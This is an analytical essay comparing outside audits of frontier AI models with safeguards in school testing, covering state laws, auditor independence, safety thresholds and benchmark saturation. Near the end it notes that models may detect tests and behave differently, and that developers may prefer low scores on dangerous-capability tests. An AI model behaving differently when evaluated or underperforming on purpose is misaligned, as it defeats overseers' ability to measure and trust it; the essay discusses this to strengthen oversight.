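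Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.01% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. If a thorough audit costs more than the fine, the law gives a developer little financial reason to pay for one, although few companies would want the public to know they had skipped it.

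### Laws about auditors, and promises

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first requires a state agency to take steps by January 2028 towards designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and to form working groups to identify standards for them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents this law as the first framework of its kind in the country.

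The other law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not audit a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Illinois's audits start a year before California's register has to exist, so there may be no public list of qualified auditors when they begin.

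Other governments are only considering such rules. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has passed a law that requires officials to study whether a similar system is feasible.

| Rule | Status in early October 2026 | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider test the model? | Must the developer publish? |
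|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models | Yes, for the most powerful models | Only if the Commission decides to | No general duty to publish results |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | A summary, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | In force | According to its own framework | No | A summary of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | According to its own framework | No | A summary of risk assessments |
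| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | According to its own framework | No, but an outsider audits compliance | A summary of risk assessments and the redacted audit |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No | No | No |

Developers have also made promises that nobody can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

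Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. An evaluator working inside a company could see abandoned tests and unflattering runs that someone reading only the final report would miss. But the evaluator would need the company's permission to stay, and possibly to publish. A school would have similar power over an examiner it had invited and could send home.

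### Who chooses the auditor?

An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. For NAEP, the federal government does all three, so a state that thinks the field staff are too strict can't replace them. In Illinois, the developer selects and pays the auditor. The Act forbids the two to have a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing a different auditor the following year.

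That leaves a large indirect reward for a friendly report. Suppose a developer that is happy with its auditor rehires it each year with a probability of 90%, and a developer that is unhappy never does. The expected number of further audits for the friendly auditor is

p / (1 − p) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

An honest report that upsets the client therefore costs the auditor nine future fees, even though the fee for this year's audit is fixed. An auditor with many clients and a reputation for rigour may accept that loss, but a new firm with one large client will find it harder to do so.

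A randomised trial with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which covered 473 factories over two years. Gujarat already required certain factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. About half the factories in the trial kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

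Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for one air pollutant were above the legal limit. When the technicians measured it, 59% were above the limit. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as marks on New York's exit exams had clustered at or just above the pass mark. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

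The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model. A second technician at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading, but a second, equally honest evaluator using a different test setup may get a very different score. Gujarat's auditors were also supposed to measure the pollution, while those in Illinois need only check the developer's paperwork and procedures. Because of these differences, the size of the trial's effect is a poor guide to what similar changes would do for AI audits. But the old Gujarat system had the same weakness as the Illinois one, because the company being audited chose the auditor.

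Illinois could fix this fairly cheaply. The Act already requires large developers to share the state's cost of administering it. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign qualified auditors to companies by lot. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward an auditor by renewing its contract.

### How much should an audit assure?

Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that developers couldn't shop for a favourable auditor. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting their new role. The paper also recommends urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

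Even an honest auditor may have seen very little, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and a suitable minimum for all leading developers. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on what the company says and a broader look at how it manages risk. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

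At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An auditor would need to be able to check, for example, that the company had not hidden a second model or bad results on computers it never mentioned. State testing officials have a much easier task, because they can use enrolment lists to see how many pupils are missing from the results.

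Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which could support an audit at AAL-2. But the Act sets no minimum level, so an auditor who mostly reads documents could comply as fully as one who interviews the engineers. Requiring each published report to state its level would at least let readers distinguish between such audits.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the model or its safeguards change, since a correct conclusion can become misleading within days. A yearly audit suits a company's procedures and lines of responsibility better than its models, which may change several times between audits.

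Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, which would gain customers if governments adopted the plan. Their claims about the need for audits are therefore worth checking, although their proposals on independence would restrict their own organisations too. The paper also proposes an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. NAEP's statute provides a modest equivalent by requiring outside testing experts to review the assessment continually.

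### Developers' safety thresholds

Under all three American laws, the developer sets its own safety thresholds, which are the levels of ability it considers dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Like a state setting cut scores, a developer can be tempted to move a threshold when a result is inconvenient, though the developer usually wants its model to stay below it.

A company can also keep a threshold but change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. In February 2026, it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is like a state keeping its pass mark for graduation but enforcing it only while its pupils are well ahead of those in neighbouring states.

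One of Anthropic's two main reasons was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is a real problem, and it had already come up in 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Imprecise tests justify a safety margin, like the one Anthropic left in that case, but they don't explain why the decision to pause should depend on a competitor's progress.

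If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. A single company can't solve this problem by keeping its promise to pause, but a common rule might, because a developer that paused would know that its competitors had to do the same. Federal testing law had a similar advantage for schools, since it required every state with a Title I grant to publish results at the same time.

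The new American laws provide only part of such a rule. In Illinois, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. The state does not decide whether the threshold is sensible, so a developer that promises very little can comply more easily than one that sets strict limits. It must still address all ten topics, and an auditor can recommend improvements to how it complies, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them.

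School testing law has the same gap, since the Secretary of Education can't set a state's standards either. But NAEP lets researchers put the states' cut scores on a common scale and see which states set lower standards. Nobody can yet compare AI developers' thresholds this way. The thresholds are mostly descriptions, such as giving significant help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and each company chooses the tests it uses to decide whether its model fits the description.

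### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

The developers covered by the Illinois law could probably afford outside testing, since the law's threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000, less than 0.1% of that amount. A full audit would also need expert staff and could cost several times as much, but even $5 million would be 1%. Such a bill could be serious for small companies, which the law excludes. A large developer might lose more money from delay than from the fee if it had to keep a finished model off the market for a month during testing. The Illinois audit avoids this because it happens once a year and doesn't hold up a release.

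A better objection is that an auditor may see trade secrets and dangerous test details. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Similarly, parents can ask to read NAEP's questions, but only in a secure room, and anyone who knowingly publishes them without authorisation commits a crime. NAEP still publishes the scores, however, and a developer's need to protect dangerous details is likewise a poor reason to withhold a result or the fact that an auditor disagreed with the company.

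The shortage of auditors is the hardest problem to solve quickly. Illinois requires an auditor to have employed or contracted experts in the safety of these models, and many such experts have worked for the developers or hope to. Strictly banning past connections could leave nobody qualified, but a looser rule would let someone audit a former employer. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer that can't find an evaluator, which also gives developers a reason not to search hard.

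Few companies have both the largest models and revenue above $500 million, so Illinois doesn't need hundreds of audit firms by 2028. It could also make better use of the few available experts by having a second team repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests, as was done in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tests and invents 20 of the results. If the second team repeats a random tenth of the 200, it has about an 89% chance of including at least one invented result. Because an AI model's results vary between runs, the team would notice an invented result only if it differed from their own by more than the usual variation. The check would therefore catch large lies much more reliably than small exaggerations.

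## Where does the comparison between schools and AI developers fail?

A second team that rechecks an AI audit can test an exact copy of the model. School inspectors cannot retest an unchanged pupil, because the pupil may remember the questions or have learned something since the first test. Most of the other differences between pupils and models make school safeguards harder to apply to AI.

### Changing the test-taker

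A school can teach its pupils better, drill them for the test or keep a few at home on test day, but it can't replace them with stronger ones. A developer can retrain its model, run many versions side by side, or submit one version for testing and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

The rule that US states must test 95% of their pupils has no clear equivalent for AI developers. There is no enrolment list of a developer's models, and the developer can make another at any time, so there is no fixed total from which to calculate 95%.

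Schools have some of this freedom too, since they can often change what their pupils are tested on. England judges secondary schools partly by Attainment 8, which adds up each pupil's grades at 16 in up to eight subjects, counting English and mathematics twice. The national average in 2014 was 49.1. In *Seven things you might not know about our schools* (2016), FFT Education Datalab calculated that it would have been 53.8 if schools had entered every pupil for eight eligible subjects and average grades had stayed the same. Schools could therefore have raised the average by almost 10% without teaching anything better. The economist Simon Burgess, commenting on the figures, pointed out that one would also need to know what the pupils gave up to take those subjects.

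A better reply is that customers often want the developer to replace the model, whereas a school that replaced its pupils would not have taught anyone anything. The replacement misleads people only when they get a different model from the one tested. Outside supervision and marking still work, provided the tester also checks the model's identity, as invigilators check candidates' identity cards.

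### A test that names the model

NAEP doesn't score individual schools, so they have little at stake in it. Outside tests of AI models usually name each model, so a good result is worth money to the developer. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with the model's scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, both built by outsiders, and on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%. Developers gain more from doing well on a test that people trust, so they will put more effort into preparing for it.

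A tester could copy NAEP by publishing only the average score of all the leading models. The average would suit a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing, and no company could advertise it. But it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two models. NAEP doesn't report results for individual schools either, but parents can get those from the state test.

However, low stakes are only one of NAEP's protections. State politicians also want good NAEP results, but they can't see the questions or send their own staff to mark the answers. Secret questions can protect an AI test in the same way, even when a developer badly wants a high score.

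FrontierMath offers some evidence on whether models score higher on problems their developer can see, because OpenAI had access to part of it and Epoch AI held out the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, among the 48 hardest problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 held-out ones. On the easier problems, it did better on the shared ones, solving 52% of them and 42% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. An older model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern on the hardest problems. It solved eight of them over two runs, and five of the eight were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

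The results on the hardest problems don't suggest that OpenAI trained these models on the solutions it held, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest advantage. The comparison also can't show whether a developer paid mathematicians to write thousands of similar problems and trained on those. Such training would raise the score on both parts, and the gain could come from drilling, real learning or both.

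Naming the models raises the stakes, so a test can no longer rely on low stakes to protect it. Secret questions and an outside tester who publishes every result still offer protection, and they become more important because the developer has more reason to get around them.

### Tests that wear out

NAEP can use questions of similar difficulty for decades because ten-year-olds learn much the same arithmetic today as they did in 1990, and average scores usually move by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation in two years. AI models improve so fast that a test they find nearly impossible can become too easy to be of much use in less time than a school system takes to revise a test.

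In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, 14 months after o4-mini's result, Astra scored 97.6%.

Astra's score comes from the corrected question set of June 2026, but the correction can't explain much of the rise. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the 48 hardest problems had been impossible to get right, 28 would have been sound, and o4-mini's three correct answers would have been worth 11% instead of 6.3%. Most of the rise must have come from better models and larger computing budgets. Astra now misses only one private problem, so the test can hardly show whether the next model is better.

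Many benchmarks have reached this stage. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 of them and called a benchmark saturated when it could no longer reliably distinguish the best models. They compared the highest score, s₁, with the fifth-highest, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = e^(−R²)

SE is the typical error of the difference between the two scores. Saturation is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, meaning 0.7 or more.

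That count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The usual formula gives an error of about 2.0 percentage points and a saturation of 0.38, which counts as moderate. But Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that a few very large tests would not dominate. In this example, using 20 instead of 400 raises the error to 9.0 points and saturation to 0.95. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

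Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't seem to keep it useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 were private. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and models still eventually solved nearly all of them. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers, but it can't and shouldn't stop a model from becoming good at mathematics.

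School records also break. Many American states have changed their tests, and England's Department for Education warns that its combined results for 11-year-olds in 2016 and 2017 are not directly comparable with later ones. It has no results for 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic led the government to cancel the tests. These breaks came from administrative decisions and a pandemic, rather than from a need to replace tests on which pupils had started getting everything right.

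When a test is replaced, AI testers can also link old and new scores in a way that schools cannot. If they keep old models, they can give them both tests on the same day and work out how the two scales correspond. This requires models that score somewhere in the middle on both tests. Astra solved nearly every problem on FrontierMath's hardest tier but hardly any on Adamczewski and Bloom's newer test, so its results are of little use for linking the two scales. To preserve a trend, testers would have to introduce each new test well before models can solve nearly every problem on the old one.

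As a fixed test wears out, it becomes less useful for tracking progress over many years. Having an outsider run the current test is still just as valuable, as long as the best models get some of its questions wrong.

### No syllabus for general ability

A curriculum sets out what pupils should learn, so a critic can check what a test leaves out. For example, schools in England give children a short test called the reception baseline soon after they start at age four or five. In its *Reception baseline assessment validity framework*, the Standards and Testing Agency defines the areas of language and mathematics that the test covers, links them to the national curriculum, and acknowledges that the test leaves out some areas of the early-years programme.

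Developers have no agreed list of this kind for general ability. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published on their models between January 2022 and November 2025. Some of these benchmarks surely measure the same things, but a developer still has many to choose from.

How much each subject counts can decide which model looks best. Suppose model A scores 90 in programming and 60 in law, and model B scores 70 and 75. If the subjects count equally, A leads by 75 to 72.5. If law counts double, B leads by about 73 to 70. Neither weighting is wrong, and AI developers have no curriculum they can use to choose between them.

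The lack of a published list of what models should learn also makes audit tests harder to interpret. In the dispute over Texas, people could at least compare the questions with a published curriculum, but there is no equivalent to consult when a model's score rises on one test of "reasoning" and stays flat on another.

People write school curricula, often after years of argument, and AI developers and their customers could write one for models too. Most buyers don't need it to cover everything. An accounting firm can list the tasks it wants a model to do, collect a few hundred examples and keep them secret. Audit tests also work well for narrow subjects such as grade-school arithmetic, for which researchers wrote new questions to match an existing test. The lack of a shared curriculum mainly weakens claims that one model is more intelligent than another. Koretz's objection about school tests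 also implies that agreeing on a curriculum would not prevent score inflation.

### When a low score is better

Developers want high scores for useful abilities but may prefer low scores for dangerous ones, because a high score can require them to add costly safeguards. The preference for low scores is plausible, but it is not always the stronger motive. For example, OpenAI advertised a 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests an ability that criminals could use.

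English schools have a similar reason to prefer low scores. Teachers assess pupils at seven, at the end of Key Stage 1, and for years the government measured schools' progress from that assessment to tests at 11. Most pupils attend one primary school throughout, so a low mark at seven makes the school's later progress look better. About one in ten schools with pupils of this age is an infant or first school, whose pupils leave at seven, eight or nine. The mark at seven is an infant school's final result, so a high mark makes the school look better.

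The marks differ in the direction one would expect. FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools appear to under perform at Key Stage 4* (2018) followed pupils who mostly finished Key Stage 1 in 2007 and took their exams at 16 in 2016:

| | Infant and first schools | All-through primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest band at age seven | 13% | 8% |
| Lowest band at age seven | 10% | 15% |
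| Average Attainment 8 score at 16 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

The infant schools' lead at seven had almost disappeared by 16. Their pupils might have moved on to worse junior schools, but Datalab's results make this less likely. At 11, pupils in all-through primaries were about one point ahead of pupils in junior and middle schools in reading and mathematics. That gap shrank by more than half when Datalab measured progress from age five instead of seven.

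Until 2003, outsiders marked the tests, and infant schools scored only slightly higher than primaries. After teachers took over the marking, the gap widened, so either infant schools were marking generously or primaries were marking strictly. FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) attributed the gap to strict marking by primaries. *Are schools altering results* (2015), in the teachers' magazine Tes, reported that primaries' scores had fallen sharply while infant schools' had stayed stable. When infant schools merged into primaries, their apparent advantage gradually faded.

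FFT Education Datalab was less certain by March 2018, when it wrote that the cause might be strict primaries, generous infant schools or both. Its later figures, in *What can we learn from Key Stage 1 scaled scores* (2018), also complicate the original explanation. The data came from 2,400 schools that volunteered it and covered more than 100,000 pupils. Infant schools were more likely than primaries to give a good assessment to pupils with the same test score. But across the whole sample, teachers judged that 77% of pupils had reached the expected standard in reading, compared with 68% on the test. If most of these teachers worked in all-through primaries, primary teachers may have been less generous than infant teachers without being harsh.

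Ruth Whymark, a primary head teacher, told Tes that she doubted schools would lower their marks on purpose, because inspectors also look at progress before the age of seven. The inspectors' checks would limit the temptation to mark low, although the published progress measures started at seven. Rebecca Allen, who directed Datalab, thought that teachers were acting in their schools' interests without being told to, and that not every primary school did this.

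The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) reports a randomised trial, covering 153 schools and 5,368 pupils, that tested the motive directly. Researchers told some schools that a new test for children starting school would be used to hold schools to account, and told others that it was only for teaching. Pupils averaged 61.8 marks in the first group and 64.5 in the second, a difference of 2.7. Pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores, which widens the 95% range for the difference to about −0.8 to 6.2 marks, so chance could explain it.

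Outsiders later retested 250 of the pupils. If teachers in the first group had marked 2.7 points too low, their pupils should have gained about 2.7 points more than the others by the retest. They gained only 0.6 points more, but the sample was too small to show whether the teachers had marked too low.

The evidence from England therefore shows that marks differed depending on which result suited the school, but not that teachers deliberately lowered them. Some schools at least considered lowering marks, since a small minority of the 296 in a survey reported in Tes' *‘Gaming’ warning over high-stakes baseline assessments* (2015) said they would stop giving children the benefit of the doubt.

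England has since moved the starting point for measuring progress to the reception baseline, and it does not show schools the numerical scores. Tes reports that the first progress results are due in 2028. Withholding the scores makes it harder for a school to aim for a particular one, but its own teachers still give the test and can mark it strictly. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Reception baseline assessment quality assurance* describes an earlier pilot of outside checks in 150 schools, set up partly because schools might report low results.

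Researchers compare state test scores with NAEP to find state scores that have risen too much. This kind of check works less well for AI developers, who may want low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Looking for scores that are too low would not be enough. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a low one may only show that the tester used a poor harness or a small computing budget. Models might also behave differently when tested, since *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) and several studies from 2025 found that they can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use.

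Independent marking and independently set cut scores still help, since an outside examiner has no reason to prefer either result. But the examiner should check an advertised score under the conditions customers will have, whereas to rule out a dangerous ability, it should give the model the best harness and largest budget it can provide and try hard to get a high score.
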